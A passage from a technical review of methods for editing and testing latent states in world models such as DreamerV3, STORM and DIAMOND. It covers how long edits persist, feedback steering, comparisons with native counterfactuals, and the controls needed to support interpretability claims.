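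Yao and colleagues tested whether LoReFT's edits failed because they pointed in the wrong direction or because they were too small, by rescaling the reference edit to the size of each LoReFT edit. For STORM on Cartpole, the rescaled reference had a sustained gain of 10.02 points and LoReFT only 0.59, so LoReFT's edits pointed in the wrong direction. For DIAMOND on Crafter, the rescaled reference gained only 0.48 points, so LoReFT's edits were too small for even the right direction to help much.

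The DIAMOND result also shows the limits of the linear approximation. In one comparison, the reference edit was rescaled to about 21% of its full size and kept less than 5% of its sustained gain, where a linear effect would have kept about 21%. The scoring may partly explain this, because a small change to the image may not be enough to turn a wrong tile into a right one.

The path-based editor, adapted from the curve method of Wurgaft and colleagues, did especially badly on two models in Cartpole. Its sustained effect was −2.94 points for DIAMOND, after a gain of 3.83 in validation, and −1.16 for STORM. Only two of its nine sustained effects were clearly above zero, and the larger was 0.60 points. An edit that follows observed activations evidently can still make the wrong change. But the editor connected a few dozen individual activations with straight segments, so this isn't a fair test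 of a smooth curve through well-estimated averages.

LoReFT on DreamerV3's Cartpole was the only clear success, with a sustained gain of 3.22 points against 0.92 for the reference. It probably beat the reference by learning a general correction for this model's errors, regardless of the requested edit. Yao and colleagues also ran a control in which the editors were supposed to leave the predicted scene unchanged, and LoReFT's sustained gain was again 3.22. Such a correction improves the predictions, but it doesn't help a researcher make a chosen change.

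The results of some probe edits did depend on the request. For STORM on Crafter, one probe method gained 2.06 points with the real request and 0.31 when the request was for no change. For DIAMOND on CoinRun, another probe method gained 2.25 points with the real request and lost 1.11 without one.

### Training an editor on later frames

The edit that most improves the current frame may not be the one that helps most later. Suppose an edit can change a fast-fading component and a slow-fading one, and the current score gives the fast one twice as much weight:

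```
factor per step            0.5 (fast)    0.97 (slow)
weight in the score        2             1

edit A = (0.8, 0.6)        gain 2.2 at once, 0.48 after eight steps
edit B = (0.6, 0.8)        gain 2.0 at once, 0.63 after eight steps
```

Edits A and B are the same size, but A is better at first and B is better later. Ordinary LoReFT trains only on the edited frame, so it would favor A.

Yao and colleagues therefore trained a second version, Delayed LoReFT, to reduce the average pixel error over the next four frames. Training adjusts only the editor, not the world model's weights. Delayed LoReFT did better than ordinary LoReFT in three of nine combinations at step 0, in five when averaged over eight steps, and in six when averaged over steps 17 to 24.

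Six out of nine is weak evidence by itself, since nine fair coin tosses give at least six heads about a quarter of the time. "Better" also includes doing less harm, as with STORM on Crafter, where the sustained effect improved only from −1.07 to −0.60. The clearest improvement was for DIAMOND on Cartpole, where the sustained gain rose from 0.32 to 3.24 points. But Delayed LoReFT gained the same 3.24 points there when no change was requested, so it too seems to have learned a general correction.

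Training only on later frames doesn't penalize the editor for damaging the current one. For DIAMOND on CoinRun, Delayed LoReFT lowered accuracy at step 0 by 8.67 points, and its sustained effect was also negative. This is a serious drawback for explaining behavior, because the edited state should represent the requested scene from the start. Training on the edited frame and later frames together might avoid this problem, but Yao and colleagues didn't test that.

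### Which part of the state carries the edit

Yao and colleagues test where an edit's effect is stored by letting the model run for one step after the edit, then resetting one part of its state to the value from the unedited rollout. If the gain over steps 9 to 24 disappears, the part they reset was carrying it. They reset z or h in DreamerV3, and z or the transformer's stored history in STORM. DIAMOND has no separate memory, so they reset either its newest frame or the three frames before it.

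| Model, task and edit | Gain with no reset | After resetting z or the newest frame | After resetting h, the history or the older frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIAMOND, Crafter, reference | 5.43 | 0.01 | 5.40 |
| DreamerV3, Cartpole, LoReFT | 4.75 | 4.74 | 0.20 |
| STORM, Cartpole, reference | 5.54 | 2.44 | 2.74 |

In DreamerV3, the effect of editing z passes into the next recurrent state h, which then carries nearly all of it. Resetting z at a later step does little because the model samples a new z from h at the next step. A researcher who checks only z after the first step could therefore miss the effect. In STORM, z and the history both carry a substantial part of it.

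In DIAMOND, the newest frame carries nearly all of the edit's effect. The comparison with the three older frames isn't quite even, because at least two of them date from before the edit and so can't differ from the unedited rollout. Still, resetting the older frames also undoes the edited frame, and that hardly mattered once the next frame had carried the change forward.

Resetting one part creates a hybrid state, so some of the lost gain could come from the mismatch between parts. As a check, the losses from the two separate resets can be added and compared with the total gain. The two should match if the effects add linearly, because resetting both parts restores the unedited rollout exactly. For DreamerV3 in the table, the losses sum to 4.56, close to the total gain of 4.75. For DIAMOND on CoinRun with Delayed LoReFT, they sum to 3.63, although the total gain was only 0.41. Both DIAMOND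 hybrids did worse than the unedited rollout, which suggests that the mismatch itself was harmful.

For three of the nine combinations, Yao and colleagues also controlled for mismatch by repeating the resets after random edits of the same size. In five of twelve comparisons, the reset removed clearly more gain after the real edit than after the random one. The largest difference was 4.62 points, for h in DreamerV3 on Cartpole with Delayed LoReFT.

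This control may be too lenient. Most random edits barely affect later predictions, so the edited and unedited rollouts stay close and parts from the two still fit together. A useful edit pushes the rollouts further apart, which could make its hybrids less natural. A stricter control would combine parts from two unedited rollouts that differ by as much as the edited and unedited ones do. The result for h in DreamerV3 is large enough that it would probably remain under this stricter control, but the smaller differences might not.

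### Corrections and counterfactuals

Every edit in RolloutFaith is meant to move a wrong prediction toward what really happened, while a counterfactual edit moves a state away from it. This difference could easily affect how long an edit lasts.

A correction is usually consistent with the model's history. If STORM has misplaced a platform, earlier frames may show where it belongs, so the model's dynamics can help keep the correction. A counterfactual edit, such as moving the ball to the right, conflicts with a history that still has the ball on the left. Berger and colleagues observed a drift toward familiar states, which could also favor corrections, since counterfactual states are often rare. So counterfactual edits may well fade faster, but RolloutFaith doesn't measure this.

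Liu and Chen's rank-4 patch is some evidence that edits can last for 12 steps in a small model trained on scenes with changes like the ones the edits make.

### Holding an edit in place

A researcher could avoid the problem of decay by editing again at every step. One way is to add the same amount each time, and another is to use feedback, which measures the current value and adds only what is missing. The table compares both with a single edit of size 1, and gives the size of the change after eight steps:

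| Factor per step | One edit | Same amount added at every step | Feedback that restores the value to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.004 | 2.0 | 1 |
| 0.97 | 0.78 | 8.0 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 2.1 | 13.6 | 1 |

Adding the edit repeatedly overshoots the target of 1, by a factor of eight for a component that the model would mostly have kept anyway. Feedback gives exactly 1 whatever the model does.

*Steering Robustness into World Action Models via Mechanistic Interpretability and Optimal Control* (Hong, Skifstad and colleagues, 2026) compared fixed addition with feedback in three robot models that predict future video and actions together. The goal was to keep the robots working when the camera had moved, the gripper started in an unusual position, or the images were noisy. Both methods use the difference between activations under normal and disturbed conditions.

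Their feedback method, WA-LQR, reduces the activations to a small number of dimensions and uses Jacobians to predict how a change will pass from one layer to the next. It then finds the corrections that best balance two costs, the distance from the target and the size of the correction:

```
minimize    Σ ( δzᵀ Q δz + δuᵀ R δu )
subject to  δz_{l+1} = A_l·δz_l + B_l·δu_l
```

Here δz is the distance from the target at layer l, δu is the correction, and Q and R set how heavily each is penalized. The feedback acts from layer to layer as the network removes noise from its prediction, and it weakens for later groups of actions. It therefore doesn't hold a latent state constant from one moment of the robot's task to the next, but it shows how feedback differs from adding a fixed correction.

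The average success rates, in percent, were:

| Model | Disturbance | No steering | Fixed addition | WA-LQR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Policy | Camera angle | 46.0 | 49.3 | 59.3 |
| Cosmos-Policy | Gripper position | 61.3 | 63.3 | 72.7 |
| Cosmos-Policy | Image noise | 26.7 | 67.3 | 58.7 |
| DiT4DiT | Gripper position | 65.7 | 65.8 | 71.7 |
| DiT4DiT | Image noise | 15.6 | 43.3 | 48.9 |
| LingBot-VA | Camera angle | 48.0 | 41.0 | 51.0 |
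| LingBot-VA | Gripper position | 72.0 | 72.0 | 75.0 |
| LingBot-VA | Image noise | 59.0 | 38.0 | 56.0 |

WA-LQR did better than fixed addition in seven of the eight rows, though many of the differences are small compared with standard errors of about four or five points. The last row shows most clearly why feedback can be safer. Fixed addition lowered the success rate there by 21 points, which Hong and colleagues attribute to oversteering, while WA-LQR lowered it by 3.

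Hong and colleagues also tested whether the layers respond linearly to small disturbances, and found that the predicted and actual outputs were nearly identical. This test is weaker than it sounds because it compares whole outputs, not the changes in them. If a disturbance changed the output by 5% at a right angle to the original output, predicting no change would still give a cosine similarity of 0.999 with the actual output. Comparing the predicted change with the actual change would be more informative.

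Feedback suits Hong and colleagues' goal of making robots succeed more often, but it is much less suitable for learning how a world model responds to an edit. If a researcher resets the ball to the right at every step, every readout will show the ball on the right, even if the model would have erased the edit within two steps. The model's dynamics may be compensating for the edit the whole time, much as later layers of a language model compensate for an ablation. The ball also can't fall, bounce or reach the paddle, so the rollout no longer predicts a game. And each new edit can bring back the same unintended change or activate the same hidden pathway, effects that might otherwise have faded.

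A researcher can recover some of the lost information from the size of the corrections. To hold a component at 1 for eight steps, feedback has to add back 0.5 at every step if the factor is 0.5, but only 0.03 if the factor is 0.97. Researchers who use feedback should therefore report how much it added at each step and run a single edit for comparison.

Repeating an edit at every step makes the most sense for a value that the environment keeps constant, such as the angle of a fixed camera or the strength of gravity. If the model lets such a value drift back after a single edit, repeating the edit can show what the model would predict if the value had stayed changed. A moving ball's position changes at every step, so the researcher should edit it once and let the model move the ball from there.

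## Comparing the edit with the same change made in the environment

If the environment is a simulator, a researcher can make the intended change there directly, for example by moving the ball in a game. They then give the model the new frame and compare the edited latent state with the one the model reaches from that frame. Liu and Chen call this second state the native counterfactual. This comparison is the strongest test available for most edits because the reference state comes from the model's normal input, not from a probe or a decoder.

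### Running the comparison

The test needs three runs of the model and one of the changed game:

1. Save the game and the model's latent state just before frame t.
2. Give the model the original frame and change nothing. This is the unedited run.
3. Give the model the original frame again and apply the edit.
4. Return to the saved game, move the ball, and give the model the changed frame. This is the native run.
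5. Continue all three runs without new observations, using the same actions and random draws, and play the changed game forward with those actions.
6. Repeat the three model runs with the policy choosing the actions.

The random draws have to match. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* points out that two rollouts can both look plausible and still fail as a counterfactual pair if their hidden background factors differ.

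A simple score compares the edit with doing nothing:

```
gap = d(edited, native) / d(unedited, native)
```

Here d is any suitable distance. A gap of 0 means that the edited run matches the native run, and a gap of 1 means that the edited run is as far from the native run as the unedited run is. Researchers can compute the gap for the activations in each policy layer, the rollout at each step, the value and the action probabilities. Comparing two native runs with different random draws shows how large a gap to expect from sampling alone. A matching action is weak evidence by itself, because a hidden pathway can also produce the right action. A hidden pathway is much less likely if the policy's activations match too.

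For z, comparing the probabilities is better than comparing the sampled codes. In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, Vakalis (2026) tested six ways of reading a task quantity from DreamerV3's latent state at four points in training. Only the posterior probabilities for z passed at every point. The sampled code, the most likely code and h all failed at every point, and combining up to 1,024 samples didn't fix this. But matching probabilities don't guarantee that the policy can use the information, because the policy receives a sample.

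In a Dreamer-type model, h_t doesn't depend on the frame at time t, so the native state has the same h_t as the unedited state. An edited h_t will therefore differ from the native h_t at frame t, however good the edit is.

The changed frame also shows the ball jumping across the screen, which may be just as unfamiliar to the model as the edit. To avoid both problems, the researcher can change the game several frames earlier, so that the ball reaches the right side by ordinary motion. The jump shows how the model reacts when a ball suddenly appears on the right, while the changed history shows what it would do if the ball had been heading there all along. The changed history is the better reference for edits to h. The researcher should choose between the two references before looking at the results.

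### Errors from the edit and errors from the model

An edited rollout can go wrong even if the edit is perfect, because world models also hallucinate without edits. *MEND* (2026) calls a rollout hallucination-free if the predicted state at every step k lies in a set R_k, which we can read as the states that the environment's true dynamics allow k steps after the start. For an edited rollout, the start has to be the changed scene. If the ball jumps back to the left one step after the edit, that is a hallucination, even though the picture now matches the unedited game.

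For any measured quantity, such as the ball's position, the native run divides the total error in two:

```
edited − environment = (edited − native) + (native − environment)
```

The first difference on the right comes from the edit. The second is the error the model makes when it receives the changed scene normally. The researcher should report both with their signs, since an edited rollout might be close to the true outcome only because the two cancel.

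### Models that predict the wrong effect

The model's share of the error can be large. Vakalis measured it for changes in action rather than latent edits, running the same action sequences from the same starting state in the environment and in the model, then comparing how much changing the action altered a task quantity five steps later.

Vakalis interpreted the model's prediction only after checking that a readout could recover the quantity from encoded real states and detect the action's effect in the real final states. Without these checks, a poor readout could be mistaken for a poor world model. The tasks were Cheetah, where a simulated animal runs, and Finger Spin, where a simulated finger spins an object. PreJEPA is a family of predictors built on a frozen image encoder. An R² of 0 or less for an effect means the prediction was no better than assuming the action changed nothing.

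| Task and model | Current quantity, R² | Effect read from real final states, R² | Effect read from predicted final states, R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, three LeWorldModels | 0.579 to 0.609 | 0.127 to 0.198 | −6.33 to −3.36 |
| Cheetah, five PreJEPA models | Passed | About 0.390 | −0.005 to 0.064 |
| Finger Spin, three LeWorldModels | 0.539 to 0.555 | 0.733 to 0.789 | −0.869, 0.287 and 0.367 |

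All 11 models predicted the effects less accurately than the same readout recovered them from real final states. On Cheetah, PreJEPA mostly predicted effects that were too small. LeWorldModel's predicted effects on speed were 1.7 to 2.6 times too large and pointed in directions almost unrelated to the true ones. This explains its very negative R² scores, because a prediction at right angles to the true effect and g times its size has an R² of about −g², or −2.9 to −6.8 here.

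The change in LeWorldModel's whole latent state still had a cosine similarity of 0.85 to 0.89 with the real change, so a researcher who compared only whole latent states would have missed the problem. A model that predicts outcomes well can also get the effect of an action wrong. Suppose the true speeds after two actions are 10.0 and 10.2, and the model predicts 10.1 and 9.9. Both predictions are within 3%, but the predicted effect of switching actions has the wrong sign.

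The exact size of the failure on Cheetah is uncertain. The readout was trained on encoded states, so it may misread predicted ones, and even in real final states it explained less than a fifth of the variation in the effects. The Finger Spin result is more convincing because the readout worked well there, and all three models still fell short of it.

### Drift behind a high reward

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, provide a baseline for how far latents drift without an edit. They start a rollout from an observed state, replay the recorded actions, and compare each predicted latent with the one the model computes from the real observations at that step. Their score, latent rollout consistency, is an R² across episodes, where 100% means perfect prediction and 0% means no better than always predicting the average latent.

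The tests covered DreamerV3, LeWorldModel and TD-MPC2, an agent that plans with a latent model trained partly on rewards. The three tasks were deliberately simple. On CartPole, DreamerV3's consistency after 10 steps was 95.2% with the true physical state as input and 63.8% with images. Consistency was lower with images partly because the models' latents encoded velocity less accurately than position.

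High reward didn't imply accurate rollouts. One version of TD-MPC2, which received single images plus the true velocities, earned a reward of 865 on CartPole, close to the 878 it earned with the full physical state. Its consistency after 30 steps was only 5.0%. The equivalent LeWorldModel had a consistency of 94.4% but earned a reward of only 195. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest that swinging the pole up requires planning more than 30 steps ahead.

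Their strongest claim, that none of the models solves its task by faithfully modeling the environment, goes somewhat beyond this evidence. The test episodes came from a random policy, while DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 had trained on experience from their own policies, so some of their errors may reflect unfamiliar states. LeWorldModel had an advantage because half of its training episodes came from the same random policy. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider describe the results as counterexamples, not as evidence about every latent world model.

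Vakalis found a closer link between reward and accuracy. Across five sizes of TD-MPC2, larger errors in predicting task quantities went with lower reward on Cheetah, with a rank correlation of −0.90. This is compatible with Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider's finding because Vakalis looked at selected quantities over the agent's planning horizon, while they scored the whole latent state up to 30 steps ahead. All five models predicted the reward itself with small errors, even the one with the worst dynamics. A correct reward prediction after an edit is therefore little evidence that the rollout is right.

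The useful measure for an edited rollout is how much lower its consistency is than the native run's. DreamerV3 samples z at random, so a single rollout gives a noisy estimate. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider averaged 500 rollouts from the same starting state, and a researcher could do the same for the edited and native runs.

### Hallucination where data are thin

Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, argue that world models hallucinate mainly because of missing data. They trained a 350-million-parameter model similar to Dreamer 4 on 200 simulated tasks, and it failed in three ways. It sometimes encoded a scene wrongly, for example by redrawing an unfamiliar maze with the walls of a maze from training. It sometimes ignored the action. Its rollouts also sometimes included impossible events, such as a Pong ball teleporting back into play after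 a point.

They tested three warning signals that need no labels. The first is the re-encoding test described earlier, applied to predicted latents. The second measures how much the prediction keeps changing as the model denoises it, and the third measures how much predictions differ between random seeds. They divided all three by the task's usual amount of motion, because busy scenes raise the signals regardless of error. On about 9,000 test sequences, each signal's rank correlation with rollout error was about 0.80 in absolute value.

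There is good evidence that missing data cause hallucination on new tasks. On ten tasks absent from training, the first model's rollouts were 12.4 decibels worse than repeating the last frame. Training the dynamics on 50 episodes per task from a random policy barely helped, and the rollouts were still 11.3 decibels worse. Retraining the encoder and decoder as well made the rollouts 2.7 decibels better than repeating the frame. Sampling the original 200 tasks more evenly gave a smaller improvement of 0.88 decibels. Hansen and Wang didn't compare architectures, so the data may not be the only cause. Their error measure also counts any difference in pixels, including blur.

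A useful counterfactual is often a rare scene, where the model is likely to hallucinate even if the edit is perfect. The warning signals should therefore be high in the native run too, and only the amount by which they are higher in the edited run is evidence against the edit.

As the maze example also shows, the native state can fail to represent the changed scene if the encoder turns an unfamiliar scene into a familiar one. An encoder that has only received frames with the paddle near the ball might encode a paddle moved away from the ball as still under it. Before using the native state as a reference, the researcher should confirm with a readout that it contains the intended change.

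### Objects that freeze when out of view

Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Current World Models Lack a Persistent State Core*, found another error that could distort a test of persistence. They gave 23 video generators an opening scene and an event, such as a cat jumping onto a bed, and had the camera turn away and come back. The cat should then have been on the bed, but the models tended to show objects as they were when the camera turned away.

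Image quality did not reliably predict this ability. Hailuo 2.3 had some of the best scores while objects were visible, but only 6.3% of its videos showed a hidden object returning clearly enough to judge, mostly because it kept the object on screen. For Gen3C, 73.0% of videos did, but it scored only 0.640 on whether the object had returned in the right state. These scores are average probabilities from a vision-language model that answered questions about each video, so 0.640 doesn't mean that 64% of the videos were right.

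Suppose someone edits an object's position just before it goes behind a wall and finds the new position intact ten steps later. If the object should have kept moving, the model has frozen it, though the result could look like excellent persistence. The edited and native runs could agree perfectly, and only the changed game would reveal the error. Lu and colleagues scored the returning object only in the 2,073 of 9,600 videos where it had disappeared and come back in a form they could judge. Edited rollouts need the same rule, since a ball that the decoder never draws can't count as a success or a failure.

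Standard tests could measure these baseline errors before anyone edits a model. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) proposes testing models on altered actions, changed objects, changed hidden states and delayed effects, including kinds of change left out of training.

### When nobody can build the scene

With recorded video or a real robot, a researcher often can't change one object and keep everything else the same. They can search the recordings for a moment that matches the intended scene, but a good agent may rarely have reached one. They can also alter an image and encode it, but the alteration may introduce artifacts that no real frame contains.

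With a robot, someone can make the same change to the real scene by hand. Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues compared real camera frames from a humanoid robot with predictions that started from the same first frame and ran for 5.5 seconds (*Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, 2026). They also looked for errors by training policies to earn unrealistically high rewards inside the world model, then running those policies on the robot to collect data where the model was wrong. They did this seven times for the humanoid. A similar search could find edits that work only because of a model error.

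A hand-arranged scene still won't reproduce hidden conditions such as wind or friction. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) proposes a partial solution for changes in action:

```
estimated outcome = observed outcome + prediction(new action) − prediction(old action)
```

Suppose a model predicts that a boat will travel 10 meters north on its old heading and 10 meters east on a new one. On the old heading, the boat actually ended up 10 meters north and 2 meters west because of a current. Adding the same 2-meter westward drift to the prediction for the new heading gives an estimate of 8 meters east. This works if the current's effect is roughly the same on both headings. It would fail if the current pushed the boat into a rock on only one of them.

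Detectors that need no labels can also help. *MEND* scores each patch of a predicted latent, so it can show where in the image a rollout has become suspicious. But a detector of implausible states can miss a rollout that is plausible and wrong. If the dynamics erase an edit and put the ball back on the left, every later state may be plausible. Without a matching scene, the researcher can show that an edited rollout is plausible and agrees with the available evidence, but not that it is correct.

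### Checking that the agent's reaction is normal

Suppose the paddle moves right after the edit. Before concluding that the agent was following the ball, the researcher should rule out other explanations:

| Control | Expected result if the edit works | Explanation it helps rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Random edits of equal size | Little change in the action | Any disturbance this large moves the paddle |
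| Wrong-target edits, such as moving a distant brick | The brick moves and the action stays the same | Any edit built with this method moves the paddle |
| Null edit, which requests no change | Nothing changes | The editing procedure itself moves the paddle |
| Graded strength | The action changes as the ball passes the paddle | The effect appears only when the edit pushes the state outside its normal range |
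| Other contexts, such as fewer lives or bricks | The action agrees with the native run in each | The edit has side effects that stay dormant in the first context |

In a state with hundreds of dimensions, a random direction may have little to do with anything the policy uses, so the real edit can easily have a larger effect than random ones. A stricter control takes differences between random pairs of natural states and scales them to the size of the real edit, measured in standard deviations. These edits change real features of the game other than the intended one. The number of random edits also limits how strong the conclusion can be. If the real edit were no different from 50 random ones, the chance that it would have the largest effect is 1 in 51, or about 2%.

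The wrong target has to be something that shouldn't affect the action. Moving a nearby brick could change where the ball goes, so a good agent might change its action.

A null edit should go through every step of the procedure, including any reconstruction or resampling. Yao and colleagues used this check to discover that one editor's apparent success had nothing to do with the change they requested.

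An effect that grows steadily with the strength of the edit, as with Zhang's pushes along probe directions, isn't enough to show that the edit acts like a real change in the ball's position. The researcher should also move the ball in the simulator by the same series of distances and compare the two curves. If the unedited run switches from left to right when the ball passes the paddle, but the edited run switches only when the ball is near the wall, the edit isn't producing the normal response.

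A hidden pathway that responds only to the intended direction could pass all five of these controls, so the comparison with native activations is still necessary.

### Editing a record of recent surprise

Aadithiyan's study of "confusion" in a small DreamerV3 uses several of these controls and shows how much depends on what the researcher measures. The model has 12 million parameters and a recurrent state h of 256 numbers. Its main task is swinging up a pole on a cart. The edited direction comes from a probe trained to tell from h whether the model's surprise is above the median. The probe's output closely follows a fading count of surprising steps:

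```
C_t = Σ γ^i · [surprise at step t − i was above the median],   γ = 0.95
```

A count in which each step's contribution halves after about 13 steps explained 80% of the variation in the probe's output, while the current surprise alone explained 52%. The probe's output therefore seems to reflect something about the recent past.

Aadithiyan also tested whether this differs from ensemble disagreement, using states with similar surprise but a ninefold difference in reconstruction error. The probe scored 0.72 at distinguishing the high-error states, and an ensemble of five models scored 0.55, where 0.5 is chance. The result didn't generalize to a pendulum task, where the probe's average score was 0.40, worse than chance.

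For the causal test, Aadithiyan removed the component of h along the confusion direction in 600 states that the probe hadn't trained on. The probe's score fell by 0.586. Removing each of 50 random directions instead changed the score by 0.001 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.026, which gives the edit a z-score of about −22. Rotating the confusion direction by about 14 degrees kept 58% of the effect, so the result doesn't depend on one exact direction.

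The comparison with random directions is weaker than the z-score suggests. In 256 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.06 with the probe's direction, so removing it barely affects the probe's reading.

How long the effect lasted is more informative:

| Steps after the edit | Effect remaining after removal | Effect remaining after substitution | Predicted from γ = 0.95 |
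|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81% | 92% | 95% |
| 5 | 60% | 79% | 77% |
| 10 | 50% | 70% | 60% |

After an initial drop, the effect of removal is multiplied by an average of 0.948 at each step, very close to 0.95. This supports the idea that h keeps a fading record, but a recurrent state tends to preserve many kinds of information for a while. A better control would fit a probe for an unrelated quantity, edit h along that probe's direction, and measure how quickly that effect fades.

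The substitution column comes from the check that used components from real states. For each recipient, Aadithiyan chose a donor with the opposite level of confusion and a similar h in every other direction. This is a good design because matching reduces the risk of an unnatural hybrid, but the match was only approximate. The average cosine similarity was 0.86, and two vectors of equal length with that similarity still differ by about half their length.

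Both edits changed the same probe's score, so their agreement doesn't show that the model uses the direction. Aadithiyan also found that the edit flipped 81.7% of decisions about whether to check a real observation, compared with 24.7% for random edits. But each decision is a cutoff applied to the probe's score, so this isn't separate evidence. Random edits hardly changed the average score, so it is odd that they flipped a quarter of the decisions. Sampling noise may be the reason, and a null edit would show how many decisions flip without any change to h.

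Two other measures, which didn't depend on the probe, were how far an imagined rollout drifted from what really happened and how well the decoder reconstructed the next real observation. The edit affected neither more than random edits did. This fits the earlier result that next-step prediction error didn't clearly change in any of five training runs, although the probe's score clearly fell in all five.

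The results support the claim that h holds a lasting record of recent surprise that a probe can read. They don't show that the dynamics, the decoder or a policy uses that record, so they don't establish Aadithiyan's conclusion that the model causally uses the signal. The study also doesn't test how a trained agent reacts, because the test states came from random actions.

Researchers could fairly easily produce a native counterfactual here by adding noise to the model's observations for a dozen steps, so that confusion arises in the normal way. They could then compare the resulting h with the edited one. If the noise changed a policy's actions and the edit to h reproduced that change, the claim that the agent uses the signal would be much stronger.

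### What each pattern of results permits

Real experiments often fit more than one row of this table, and the most restrictive row sets the limit on the claim.

| Result | What the researcher can claim | What remains unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| The picture is clean, but the state is much rarer than the native state | The decoder can draw the changed scene from this state | The agent's reaction is normal |
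| The edited and native states are equally rare | The scene is rare, so rarity doesn't count against the edit | The model is accurate in this scene |
| The state is typical, but the edit is soon lost | The edit had whatever immediate effect the researcher measured | The model predicted the future of the changed scene |
| The action is right, but later activations are abnormal | This edit can cause the action | The agent normally chooses the action this way |
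| The edit has no effect, but the native run changes the action | The edit missed something that the policy uses | The agent ignores the ball |
| Random or null edits work equally well | The policy is sensitive to disturbance or to the procedure | The ball's position caused the action |
| The edited and native runs agree, but the changed game differs | The edit reproduces the model's own response, including its error | The predicted future is correct |
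| The native run matches the changed game, but the edited run doesn't | The edit caused the error | The model can't predict this scene |
| All the runs agree and the controls pass | The edited information is enough to produce the normal response in the contexts tested | The same holds in other contexts, or no other part of the state carries the information |

In an invented example, a researcher edits z in a Dreamer-type agent that plays Breakout. The paddle is at 0, and the edit moves the ball from −0.6 on the left to +0.6 on the right.

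| Invented run | Probability of moving right | Value | Ball position after five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.08 | 5.1 | −0.50 |
| Edited | 0.81 | 4.1 | 0.10 |
| Native | 0.86 | 4.0 | 0.55 |
| Changed game | Not applicable | Not applicable | 0.70 |

The decoded picture shows one sharp ball on the right. The edited state is rarer than 99% of natural states, but the native state is too, so rarity doesn't count against the edit. The gap between the edited and native states is 0.06 for the action and 0.09 for the value. The edit gives a 0.81 probability of moving right, compared with 0.05 to 0.19 for random edits and 0.08 for the null edit. A few units in the policy are outside their natural range, but limiting them to that range lowers the probability only to 0.79. The immediate reaction to the edit therefore looks normal.

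The rollout is less successful. After five steps, it places the ball 0.60 too far left compared with the changed game. The edit accounts for 0.45 of this error and the model's own prediction for 0.15. The eighth row of the results table fits this result best, because most of the error comes from the edit. The gap for the ball's position is 0.43, so the researcher can't use this rollout to show what the model predicts.

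The researcher then repeats the test with one life left. The agent still moves right with probability 0.84 in the native run, but with only 0.35 in the edited run. Either something in the edit must interact with the number of lives, or the policy must get more of the ball's position from h on the last life. The researcher can claim that changing the ball's position in z is enough to nearly reproduce the agent's normal first move when it has lives to spare, but not on the last life, where the edit misses part of what drives the agent's response.
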